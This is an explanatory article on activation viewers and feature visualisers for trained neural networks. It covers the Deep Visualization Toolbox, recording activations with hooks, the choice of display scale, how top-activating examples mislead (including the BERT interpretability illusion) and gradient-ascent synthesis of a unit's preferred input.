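# Activation viewers and feature visualisers: finding and checking what the units of a trained neural network detect

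## What activation viewers and feature visualisers are

An activation viewer is software that displays the numbers inside a trained neural network while the network processes an input, such as a photograph, a webcam picture or a sentence. With a feature visualiser, the user picks one part of the network, and the software builds an input, usually an image, to which that part responds strongly. Researchers use both to find out what the parts of a network detect, because training leaves no record of it. Training adjusts the network's weights automatically, and reading them one by one gives almost no idea of what the network does with a picture. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier used in much of the early work, has about 60 million weights.

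### A small network

The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. For example, the image might be six by six greyscale pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the filter might be three by three, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by the corresponding weights and adds the products. The sum is 3 over a patch that is white in its right column and black elsewhere, and 0 over a patch of even grey. It is −3 over a patch that is white in its left column and black elsewhere, and the network then replaces this negative number with 0, as most convolutional networks do.

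The filter fits in sixteen positions, so it produces a four-by-four map of numbers, which are high where the image goes from dark to light. Each number is an activation, and the whole map is a channel. A layer with eight filters has eight channels. Filters in the second layer take all eight maps as input, so one of them can respond to a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. Later layers do the same over larger areas of the image, and the last layer has one output for each class, such as cat or dog. "Unit" is the general word for any part of the network whose activation someone inspects. It may be a single neuron, a whole channel (measured, for instance, by the highest value in its map) or one of the learned features that newer methods extract from a layer.

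Feature visualisation also needs the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each pixel. Each slope is how much the activation rises when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. For the edge filter, the slopes are the weights, so brightening the right column raises the activation, brightening the left column lowers it, and brightening the middle column has no effect. A faint edge, with 0.4 in the left column and 0.6 in the right, gives an activation of 0.6. Moving each pixel in the outer columns by 0.1 in the direction of its slope changes these values to 0.3 and 0.7 and doubles the activation to 1.2. Three more steps make the left column pure black and the right column pure white, which gives an activation of 3, the most this filter can reach with pixels between 0 and 1. The resulting patch is the filter's preferred input.

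Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that the preferred pattern of a first-layer unit is proportional to its filter, so a plot of the unit's weights is enough to show it. This doesn't work from the second layer upwards, where the slopes of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels depend on the image. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, calculates these slopes layer by layer from the unit back to the pixels. Training alters the weights while the images stay fixed, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes feature visualisation as exchanging these roles, so that the image changes and the weights stay fixed.

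### The Deep Visualization Toolbox

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which combines a viewer and a visualiser in one window. It is still the easiest way to see how the two work together. The toolbox comes with a network, nearly identical to AlexNet, that the team trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers. In the fully connected layers, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and the order of the units on the screen no longer has any meaning.

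The user points a webcam at something or loads a picture, and one pane displays a whole layer. For conv5, the pane shows 256 greyscale squares, one per channel, in a 16 by 16 grid. Each square has 13 by 13 points, which makes 43,264 activations in all. The order of the squares is arbitrary, but the layout inside each square follows the picture, so activity in the top left of a square corresponds to something in the top left of the scene and moves when that object moves.

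Selecting a square fills the remaining panes with material about that channel:

- an enlarged view of its 13 by 13 activations for the current picture;
- a deconvolution view, which marks the pixels of the current picture that are responsible for the activation;
- nine synthetic images, which the software made by gradient ascent from random starting images;
- the nine patches from the training photographs that produced the channel's highest activations;
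- the deconvolution views of those nine patches.

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method starts at the selected channel and passes the signal backwards through the layers to the pixels, keeping only the positive values at each layer. This produces a faint version of the picture that shows mainly the parts that activated the channel. The same pane of the toolbox can also show ordinary backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change to each pixel would change the channel's activation.

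The layer display and the backward views run live on any model that works in Caffe, the software framework underneath. The three blocks of nine are image files computed in advance, though the screen doesn't show this difference. According to the toolbox's instructions, reprinted in the *Deep Visualization Toolbox* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the search for the nine top patches alone took 40 hours for all units. Users who bring their own network can therefore use the live views at once but have to compute the image files before they can see the three blocks.

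Yosinski and colleagues argue for displaying raw activations because their network has a single path from input to output. Everything that contributes to the classification passes through every layer, so a display of one complete layer leaves nothing out. The layers are also small enough to display in full, and even the largest, conv1, fits into a square of 550 by 550 screen pixels. With all the activations on screen, the user still has to work out what the units respond to.

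### With a dataset and without one

Yosinski and colleagues divide the methods for interpreting single units into two groups. Dataset-centric methods need the trained network and data to run through it. They include the nine top patches and deconvolution, which always works on a particular image. Network-centric methods need only the network, and the standard example is gradient ascent from a random image. The live camera view is a little hard to classify because it needs inputs, but the user creates them on the spot.

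A search through a dataset can find only what the dataset contains. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), describes two more problems. A photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch, and a unit's top nine images may all show just one of several things it responds to. Erhan and colleagues had already found that they had no principled way to decide how many top examples to keep for a unit, or how to combine them into one account of what they share.

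Synthesis avoids part of this problem because it changes pixels only in ways that raise the activation. It also works when the training data are unavailable, as they often are. However, gradient ascent alone tends to produce unrecognisable images full of extreme pixel values, high-frequency texture and repeated fragments of pattern. Regularisers, which are penalties and operations that steer the process towards readable images, reduce this problem. But they also partly determine what the image looks like, so a user may reasonably want to see photographs alongside it.

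The methods share a single screen because each can expose a mistake that another would not. From the top nine patches alone, a user would have labelled one conv5 channel a dog-face detector, but the live view showed that it also responded to printed flowers.

### From 2009 to the browser

The search for preferred inputs is older than the networks. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem, which they called activation maximisation. They held the network's weights fixed, limited the overall size of the pixel values, and searched for the input that activated the unit most. Their small networks worked on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of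 12 by 12. From nine random starting points, the procedure mostly arrived at the same pattern. This surprised the team, who took it as a sign that one picture characterises a unit well. Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues reported similar convergence but considered it a defect, because when a unit responds to several kinds of thing, the procedure produces a picture of only one. Their interpretation seems safer for large networks.

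Yosinski and colleagues credit two advances from 2013 as forerunners. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied gradient ascent to the output units of a convolutional network and, with a penalty on large pixel values, obtained slightly discernible pictures of the classes. Zeiler and Fergus published deconvolution. Based on what they saw with it, they made the filters in the early layers smaller, and the altered network set a new best result on ImageNet.

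After 2015, viewers and visualisers mostly developed separately. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published synthetic images for every channel of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. They also drew a distinction the field still uses, between feature visualisation, which generates examples of what a part of a network responds to, and attribution, which identifies the part of an input responsible for a response. By these definitions, the toolbox's deconvolution pane is an attribution tool. The code library for this work was Lucid, which its tutorial calls "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". DeepDream, famous for its hallucinatory pictures, had run activation maximisation on all the units of a layer together.

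In April 2020, as The Next Web's *Is this what machines see when they dream?* (2020) reported, OpenAI released Microscope, a website of images made with Lucid for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine vision models (OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers). It lets people look up units quickly and gives each one a fixed address, but it has no camera pane. OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement gives the example of a researcher who claims that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector in the layer before. Anyone can follow three links to see the images for these units. Before Microscope, checking such a claim took minutes per neuron, and producing the images for a whole network could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors.

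Most of this software is no longer updated. The toolbox's code last changed in January 2020, according to a February 2024 record, and it requires a modified version of Caffe that the user has to compile. Lucid's developers have archived its repository, which last changed in February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. Google's researchers wrote Lucid for the TensorFlow framework, but it does not support TensorFlow 2. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the Microscope site. Lucent adapts Lucid's methods for the PyTorch framework and has an interface in which the user selects a layer and generates images for it, though its documentation still has a "TODO" in place of a link.

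Newer tools mostly run in a web browser. *asanAI* (2025) presents a toolkit for building and training networks without writing code, which can also synthesise images that activate chosen neurons. *NeuroViz* (2026) displays a network's forward and backward passes in real time while it trains. For language models, Neuronpedia is a website for browsing neurons and the learned features that sparse autoencoders extract. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer that a Python package serves as a local web page. It lays out a prompt as a grid, with a column for each token (a word or piece of a word) and a row for each layer. In Gemma-3-4B, the model the paper studies, each cell holds 2,560 numbers. The viewer shows the word that those numbers most strongly predict as the model's next output, instead of plotting the numbers as the 2015 toolbox would have. This makes the cell far easier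 to read but omits much of the information in it.

### Three questions about a unit

A user looking at a unit can ask what activates it, whether a description of it predicts its response to new inputs, and whether it affects the network's output. The tools above were built mainly to answer the first question, but users can easily make claims about the other two based on that answer alone.

In the toolbox's network, the nine image patches that most strongly activate channel 151 of conv5 are all human faces, and on the live display the channel also responds to a cat and a lion. "Animal and human faces" is therefore a reasonable description, but so far it only summarises pictures that somebody has already looked at. A test would count how often the description correctly predicts the channel's response to pictures chosen beforehand, including some that should not activate it, such as a clock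 or a plate with two olives on it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that visualisation risks overgeneralisation for this reason, and calls for further experiments before anyone relies on claims based on visualisation.

ImageNet has no class for faces, but Yosinski and colleagues explain that the channel provides partial information useful for deciding among the classes that do exist. That may well be right, but a display of the channel's activations cannot show how later layers use it. The toolbox's closest evidence is its slopes, which measure the effect of a very small change to a unit on one image. A more direct test is to set the channel to zero (ablation), rerun the rest of the network and see whether the predicted classes change.

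MicroLens has this kind of intervention built into the viewer. In an experiment with it, Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. The intermediate step, *Texas*, is readable in the grid both at the city's name and at the position where the answer begins. Replacing the state or country with another at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The word was just as visible at the answer position, but the model did not use it there.

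## Recording how units respond to real inputs

### Attaching a recorder

A network keeps a layer's activations only until later layers have used them, so a viewer has to copy them as they appear. In PyTorch, viewers usually do this with a forward hook, a function that the user attaches to a layer. PyTorch runs this function each time a layer has computed its output, according to *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the documentation page for the version that covers every layer at once. The function receives the layer's input and output and can change the output, so the user can later use a hook to switch a unit off.

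PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* describes a second method. The software traces the network's calculations, and the user names the points to record. The software then builds a new model that returns the activations at those points and leaves out everything after them. Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* does much the same in Keras, another framework, with a small classifier of cats and dogs. The new model takes one picture and returns nine blocks of activations, one for each convolutional or pooling layer. For a photograph of a cat, the first block holds 32 channels of 178 by 178 values, and the sixth channel appears to detect diagonal edges. If the same network is trained again, the sixth channel may have a different filter.

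A recorder can store the wrong numbers without any error message. In *Inconsistencies in getting intermediate layer outputs*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, a user recorded what should have been the same layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, by both methods and got very different values. The hook was on a whole group of layers instead of the single layer the user wanted. It also kept a reference to the output instead of a copy, so the recorded numbers changed when ResNet-50 overwrote them with the results of two later steps, an addition and a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0). Once the hook was on the right layer and copied the output, the two methods gave exactly the same values. Comparing the methods on one picture takes a minute and seems worth doing before interpreting a display.

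The activation viewer then arranges the channels on the screen in a grid, such as the toolbox's 16-by-16 grid. With a one-pixel gap between the 13-by-13 maps, all of conv5 fits in a square 223 pixels wide.

### Choosing the brightness scale

A greyscale pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 255 (white), while an activation has no natural maximum. Someone therefore has to choose which activation value to show as white, and that choice can change what the display seems to show.

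Deep Learning with Python scales each channel separately. The code subtracts the channel's average, divides by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), multiplies by 64, adds 128 and limits the result to the range 0 to 255. The average activation therefore always becomes 128, and activations about two or more standard deviations above it appear white.

Suppose channel A has an activation of 50 at the nine positions covering a face and 0 at its other 160 positions, while channel B has 0.5 at the same nine positions and 0 elsewhere. If each channel is scaled separately, the two images are identical, with a white patch on a grey background of about level 113. On a single scale for the whole layer, with 50 as white, channel A has a white patch on black, but channel B's patch is at level 2 or 3, too dark to tell from black. Separate scales are better for finding out what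 a weak channel responds to, and a shared scale is better for seeing which channels respond strongly at the moment. The book's code can also mislead because it leaves a channel that is 0 everywhere black, so an activation of 0 can be grey in one square of the grid and black in the next.

Live video makes the choice more important, because the software may recalculate the scale for every frame. If the face leaves the scene and only camera noise remains in channel A, with activations up to 1, separate scaling makes the noise as bright as the face was. Fixed limits prevent this, and the highest activations over a few hundred ordinary pictures would give reasonable ones. *Visualizing Results*, the manual of the attribution heatmap library Zennit, describes the same choice. The library scales each image between its own lowest and highest value by default, but two settings let the user fix these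 limits instead.

Even on a fixed, shared scale, brightness is a poor guide to importance. Yosinski and colleagues report that in the first layer, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five filters for the finest patterns, which would be almost invisible on such a scale. They suspect that the next layer compensates by giving these weak channels larger weights, so a dim square may affect the result as much as a bright one.

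### In front of the camera

Yosinski and Lipson demonstrated the live display in 2014, before the toolbox came out. In *Playing with Convnets*, visitors stood in front of a camera and saw in real time the activations they caused throughout a trained network. The toolbox works the same way, and how useful it is depends on what the user does with the objects in the camera's view.

The user can start with an empty scene to see which channels are already bright, then bring in one object and look for a channel that responds. If the bright patch stays where it was when the object moves, something in the background is causing it. Turning the object, bringing it closer or changing the light shows how much its appearance can vary before the channel stops responding. Covering part of the object helps to find the part that matters. If the response to a face disappears when a hand covers the eyes but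 remains when the hand covers the mouth, the channel probably depends on something near the eyes. The hand is a new object that may itself affect the response, so the user can repeat the test with a sheet of paper. Putting two objects side by side may reveal a second thing that activates the same channel.

Channel 2 of conv5, the apparent dog-face detector, was found to respond to flowers too, in roughly the following way. The scene that Yosinski and colleagues printed shows a cat and a flowered blanket, and the network's top two answers are "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard". Channel 2 was active at two places where there were flowers, one at the bottom of the picture and one halfway up the right side. The channel's synthetic images contain some hint of flowers, but its nine photographs and their deconvolution views contain none. For channel 111, all the evidence is consistent. The channel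 was strongly active at the cat's face, its nine photographs are of cats, and its synthetic images contain catlike fur and ears.

The team moved about in front of the camera and found that channel 151, which detects human, cat and lion faces, kept responding despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. ImageNet's classes don't include faces, or the text and shoulders that other channels in this layer detect. Yosinski and colleagues had expected the network to represent such things across many channels, and were surprised to find single channels in conv4 and conv5 that detect text, flowers, fruit and faces. They mention a similar 2014 result by Zhou and colleagues, in which networks trained only to recognise kinds of scene, such as playgrounds and restaurant patios, had learned to detect chairs, books and sofas. However, some channels matched no natural object or part, and the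 team left open how much of what the network has learned is spread over several channels.

The last three layers were less stable on webcam input than much of conv5. When the team loaded photographs from Flickr or Google Images, the network was often right and nearly certain. A typical webcam picture of a person at a desk contains none of the 1,000 classes, so the team expected low and steady probabilities. The probabilities were low but changed constantly, often in response to nothing more than camera noise, and the two fully connected layers before the output were similarly unstable. These are impressions from watching a screen, and the paper gives no measurements of the flicker, but they suggest some caution about relying on a single webcam frame in the late layers, since the next frame may look quite different.

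### Whether a full display leaves anything out

Yosinski and colleagues are right, in one sense, that a display of one complete layer leaves nothing out, because all the information their network uses to classify an image passes through every layer. Anyone with conv5's 43,264 activation values and the weights of the later layers could calculate the classification without the picture.

The display contains less information than the activations themselves. It rounds each activation to one of 256 levels, and a person looking at it notices bright patches, whereas the next layer adds up weighted contributions from all 256 channels. The flicker the team observed in the first fully connected layer is evidence that this matters. That layer takes its input only from conv5, through a pooling step, and the same input always gives the same output, so conv5 must have changed whenever the layer flickered.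 The changes were presumably too small, or spread over too many channels, for anyone to notice.

Skip connections weaken the claim further. A block of layers in ResNet-50 computes something from its incoming activations and adds the result to them. If an incoming activation is 7 and the block computes 0.5, the sum is 7.5. A recorder on the last convolutional layer inside the block captures only the 0.5, because the 7 bypasses that layer. The layer is therefore not a bottleneck, and even a complete display of it leaves out much of what later layers receive. A recorder placed after the addition captures 7.5. Nothing bypasses that point, so the argument still holds there, but the display doesn't show that 7 of the 7.5 came from earlier blocks. Standard transformer language models also add each layer's result to a running total, so they have the same problem.

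The choice of recording point therefore matters more than it did in 2015. The PyTorch tool treats the additions as separate recording points, with names such as "layer4.1.add". It also accepts short names like "layer4", which refer to the last operation in that group, but PyTorch warns that this may not be the operation the user intended. Arik Poznanski's later version of the toolbox adds support for ResNet and Inception, which the original did not cover because it was designed for single-path networks.

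The other difficulty is the number of activations. The small cat-and-dog classifier in Keras has only 1.6 million trainable weights, but its first layer has about a million activations, more than three times as many as the largest layer of the 2015 network. In Gemma-3-4B, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 2.56 million numbers per layer, more than the number of pixels on a full-HD screen. Nobody can watch all of these at once, so users have to choose which units to look at before they start.

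### Ranking a dataset

A dataset search runs the same large collection of inputs through the network and records how every unit responds. For each unit, the software reduces the response to each input to one number and sorts the inputs by that number. The inputs at the top of the list are the unit's top-activating examples.

There is more than one way to reduce a channel's activation map to a single number. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes a neuron, which is one channel at one position, from the whole channel, and notes that the choice between them arises in a dataset search just as it does in synthesis. The whole channel can be scored by its highest value or its average. If one picture gives an activation of 50 at one of 169 positions and 0 elsewhere, and another gives 5 everywhere, the first scores higher by highest value (50 to 5) and the second by average (5 to 0.3). Using the highest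 value therefore favours pictures with one small matching object, while using the average favours pictures filled with a matching texture. The toolbox used the highest value.

It makes sense to keep every score, not only the top nine. For 256 channels and 1.3 million photographs, this comes to about 333 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes, which is little to store after a search that took the toolbox 40 hours. With all the scores, the user can go back later for examples from lower down the list or draw a histogram for each channel. Poznanski's version of the toolbox draws these histograms and uses them to find channels that never respond, which may mean that something went wrong in training.

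### Sampling the whole range

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of neurons, criticises the usual reliance on the most activating images because they reflect only the extreme end of a neuron's activation distribution and may not represent its overall behaviour.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides the range from 0 to a neuron's highest activation into eight equal steps and calculates what fraction of the images in each step belongs to each class. For neuron 136, the top step consists of snow scenes, but the neuron responds to dogs at lower activations. Methods that look only at the top examples miss the response to dogs.

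The steps should cover equal ranges of activation, not equal numbers of images. Most units are near zero on most inputs, so if the images were split into eight groups of equal size, six or seven of the groups would fall at the bottom of the range. With equal steps of activation, the upper groups may contain only a handful of images. Printing the count beside each group of examples lets the user judge how much evidence the group provides.

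Sometimes the user needs examples from the middle of the activation range to find a problem. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) tests this on images in which other properties correlate with the correct label, so that a model can learn to rely on them. Examples from the middle of the range revealed a bias that the model was known to have learned, which the top examples did not show. The middle of the range also contained images that broke the correlation, and further training on such images improved the model's performance on the groups it had handled badly. This is fairly good evidence that the middle examples had revealed a real fault.

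*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) concludes that networks use activations of all sizes, so a unit's lower activations are worth describing too. The paper tests this by masking the activations of a late layer one range at a time. If only the highest activations mattered, masking them should change the predictions far more than masking the others. The lowest range is a partial exception. It mattered less than the others, and most neurons received the same vague labels there, such as "sky or blue", so it probably deserves less attention.

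Practice has only partly moved beyond using the few samples that activate a feature most strongly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its own descriptions of learned features in language models with two existing kinds. According to the paper, Neuronpedia's descriptions seem to be based on the top few text samples, but the procedure is not documented in detail. A newer method, MaxAct*, draws 15 samples at random from the top 1,000. These samples are more varied, but in a collection of a million passages they still come from the top 0.1 per cent.

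### Selecting examples above a threshold

Many searches show a selection of the items whose activation exceeds some threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues analyse how this rule affects the examples in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They start from the premise that high activations become rarer as they get higher, so most items above a threshold are only just above it.

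They measure the effect by the share of selected items that lie within a small distance δ of the threshold m. For small δ, this share is approximately h(m) × δ, where

h(m) = f(m) / (the area under f above m)

and f is the density of the unit's activations, that is, how common each activation is. Statisticians call h the hazard rate. If a unit's activations followed a normal curve, for example, 58 per cent of the items more than one standard deviation above the average would be within half a standard deviation of the threshold. With the threshold at three standard deviations, the share would be 83 per cent. Raising the threshold in the hope of getting clearer examples therefore produces stronger ones, but an even larger share of them are borderline.

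The paper's second point is that the selection changes abruptly with the threshold, since an item just below the threshold has no chance of appearing and an item just above it has a full chance. Zhou and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two selections, can become infinite after an arbitrarily small change of threshold. An infinite value can reflect a very small difference, however, because the measure becomes infinite whenever one selection contains anything that the other excludes.

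In the paper's own experiment, on an artificial two-dimensional distribution, raising the target for the average activation by 0.08 changed between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of the selection, depending on the starting level. A softer rule excludes nothing and gives each item a weight proportional to exp(βs), where s is its activation and β sets how strongly the rule favours high activations. With β at 0.5, an item whose activation is 4 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much. Under this rule, between 1.3 and 1.9 per cent of the selection changed. The difference is real but modest, and it hardly supports the paper's statement that tiny changes of threshold can lead to qualitatively different pictures.

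A finite dataset also limits the softer rule. As β grows, nearly all the weight falls on the few highest items, so the rule returns the usual top-activating examples. Zhou and colleagues describe such a search as collapsing to a few extreme prototypes. Random picks above a threshold tend to be borderline, while top-nine lists tend to be extreme. Showing examples at equal steps of activation, with the value printed under each, protects against both problems.

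The paper's remedy is to generate images with a diffusion model instead of searching for them. Its study with human and AI raters compares three ways of synthesising images but includes no retrieved photographs, so it does not show that the generated images are easier to interpret than well-chosen real ones.

### A unit whose top nine mislead

A unit's top examples can be far from its usual behaviour. In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 images, 500 of which contain a face, and the description being tested for a unit is "faces". The unit fires, meaning that its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, on 450 of the face images and on 900 of the other 9,500.

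Recall is the share of face images on which the unit fires, which is 450 out of 500, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that are on faces, which is 450 out of 1,350, or 33 per cent. Although two thirds of its firings are on images without faces, its top nine images may all be faces, since this only requires nine face images to activate the unit more strongly than any image without a face.

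Nine images drawn at random from the 1,350 would expose the problem, because about three would be faces and the chance that all nine would be is roughly one in 20,000. Raising the threshold may make the description look better. If the unit fires on 180 faces and 20 other images at twice the threshold, precision rises to 90 per cent and recall drops to 36 per cent. "Faces" then describes the unit's strong responses well but its weak responses badly, and a report that leaves out the threshold could present either figure as the truth.

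Precision also depends on the proportion of images that contain faces. At the original threshold, the unit fires on 9.5 per cent of the images without faces. In a dataset of 500 face images and 500 others, the same unit would fire on 450 faces and about 47 others, giving a precision of about 90 per cent. Recall does not depend on this proportion, though it does depend on which faces the dataset contains.

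*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) makes similar counts for a real network. It takes the three best labels for each of 64 neurons, collects pictures for each label with Google Images, and counts how many matching and non-matching pictures activate the neuron at several thresholds. When neurons share a label, as neurons 0 and 63 share "building", it also counts the pictures that activate both. These counts are a first step towards the scored tests of descriptions that researchers now run on new inputs.

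### One neuron and several datasets

Changing the dataset can change the description of a unit as well as its precision. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues discovered this by accident in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, represents a sentence by 768 numbers, which the team read at a marker that stands for the whole sentence. They treated each number as a neuron. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and looked at the sentences that activated neuron 221 most. The top ones asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect questions about songs.

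The team then repeated the search on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia without changing the model. The top sentences now began with a date and reported an event, such as the ramming of a German bomber in September 1940. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Each list alone would have persuaded most readers that they knew what the neuron detected.

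To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences in four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a second and larger sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top examples or random ones. Some sets came from random directions, arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons.

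| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) |

The patterns in the top examples were therefore real, but they rarely carried over from one dataset to another. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The figure for random directions is an equal problem for interpreting neurons. If an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces patterns as often as a single neuron does, finding a pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the model.

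The team offers three causes. The first is that the datasets contain very different kinds of language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's 768 numbers which dataset a sentence came from, so a neuron's top sentences come from different regions in each dataset. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations also differed, overlapping in only 38 per cent of comparisons between two datasets. In the rest, all ten from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other. Many top examples from a narrow dataset would therefore rank lower in a broader one, which is another reason to sample the whole range of activations.

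The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours and therefore similar, even if the direction has no meaning. A few unusual sentences also recur among the top examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1 per cent of the Quora questions made up 48 per cent of all top examples. The illusion persisted even when the team removed the most isolated 10 per cent.

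The third cause is differences between annotators. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns found per set. Someone who labels units alone cannot know where they fall in this range.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some patterns that held more widely. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In the Quora questions, this happened for 27.8 per cent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 per cent by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some directions in BERT do seem to have a stable meaning. Top ten lists are a poor way to find them, and the team advises testing any description on several datasets.

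Later papers have mostly argued from this result. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites it as showing that none of the concepts found in a dataset reflects what a single neuron encodes, which goes a little further than the original, given those 1.9 per cent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may escape the illusion, because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently than most, and because its top prompts for each neuron come from at least two parts of The Pile, a deliberately mixed collection of text. The mixture helps, but it is a weaker check than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. A stricter check would search each part of The Pile separately and see whether every search gave the same description. The 2021 experiments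 cover one model and mainly its final layer, with only an informal look at two earlier layers, and the team called for repeats with other language models and with images.

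## Synthesising a unit's preferred input

The BERT experiments show how much a unit's top examples can depend on the dataset. Gradient ascent needs no dataset, because the software builds the input in many small steps. But the user has to make other choices, and each can change the resulting picture.

### The objective and the update

Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as

x* = argmax over x of [aᵢ(x) − R(x)]

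where x is an image, aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i for that image, and R(x) is a penalty that is larger for unwanted images, such as very noisy ones. "Argmax" means the x for which the expression in brackets is highest. An image in their network has 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the search has to set 154,587 numbers. The network receives every photograph with the average ImageNet image subtracted. A value of 0 therefore stands for the average colour at that position, not for black.

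No formula gives x* directly. The software starts from a random image and repeats a small step:

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

The arrow means "replace x with". The term ∂aᵢ/∂x is the gradient, η is the step size, and r is an operator that makes an image slightly tidier, for example by blurring it. The software repeats this step, recalculating the gradient for each new image, until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps is complete. The penalty R doesn't appear in this version because r replaces it.

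### One update by hand

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, x₁ to x₄, and a unit takes its input from two filters in the layer below. The coarse filter responds to a dark left half and a bright right half, and the fine filter responds to dark and bright pixels in alternation:

c = −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄

f = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄

The unit's activation is a = c + 3f. Both filters' outputs stay positive in what follows, so the network never replaces them with 0. Adding up the weights for each pixel gives slopes of −4, 2, −2 and 4.

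The random starting image is (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3), and the unit's activation for it is 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the gradient step adds a tenth of each slope to its pixel. This changes the image to (−0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7) and raises the activation to 4.6. If r then shrinks every value by 10 per cent, the update ends with the image at (−0.27, 0.18, −0.09, 0.63) and the activation down to 4.14.

The shrinking makes the activation level off at 36, for the image (−3.6, 1.8, −1.8, 3.6). Without it, every step would add another 4 to the activation, and the pixel values would grow without limit. The preferred input is an alternating pattern, although the unit also responds to a plain edge.

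### What an operator can do that a penalty cannot

Shrinking the pixel values has the same effect as a penalty. If R(x) is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, its slope at each pixel is 2λ times that pixel's value, and a step of size η against this slope multiplies the value by 1 − 2ηλ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the penalty form. Blurring also has a penalty form, and Lucent's documentation describes minimising one of its objectives as equivalent to blurring the input at each step.

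Yosinski and colleagues call the operator form "strictly more expressive" because some operators match no penalty. One of theirs sets to 0 the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Suppose a unit has a slope of 1 for pixel p and 2 for pixel q, and the operator removes whichever contributes less. The matching penalty would have to be p²/2 plus a constant where p contributes less, and q²/2 plus a constant where q contributes less. On the border between these regions, p = 2q, so the penalties are 2q² and q²/2, plus their constants. The difference between them changes with q, so no choice of constants makes them agree along the whole border.

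The practical advantage is probably greater than the mathematical one, because an operator can be any routine that accepts an image, even one with no usable gradient, and can be applied at every step or only occasionally. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) uses a search as its operator, running 100 iterations after each gradient step to find a nearby image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels.

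Papers differ on whether to apply r before or after adding the gradient. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues apply r to the old image and then add the gradient, so the final gradient step is not regularised. The 2015 version applies r after adding the gradient.

### Where the noise comes from

Without r, the search produces noise. In an example from the 2019 survey, the search starts from a random image and raises the "bell pepper" output of a network similar to AlexNet. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognise anything in it. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't help, and that a long run brings out some of what the unit detects but still leaves mostly noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar artefacts when the target is a combination of units that represents a concept, such as a car or a horse.

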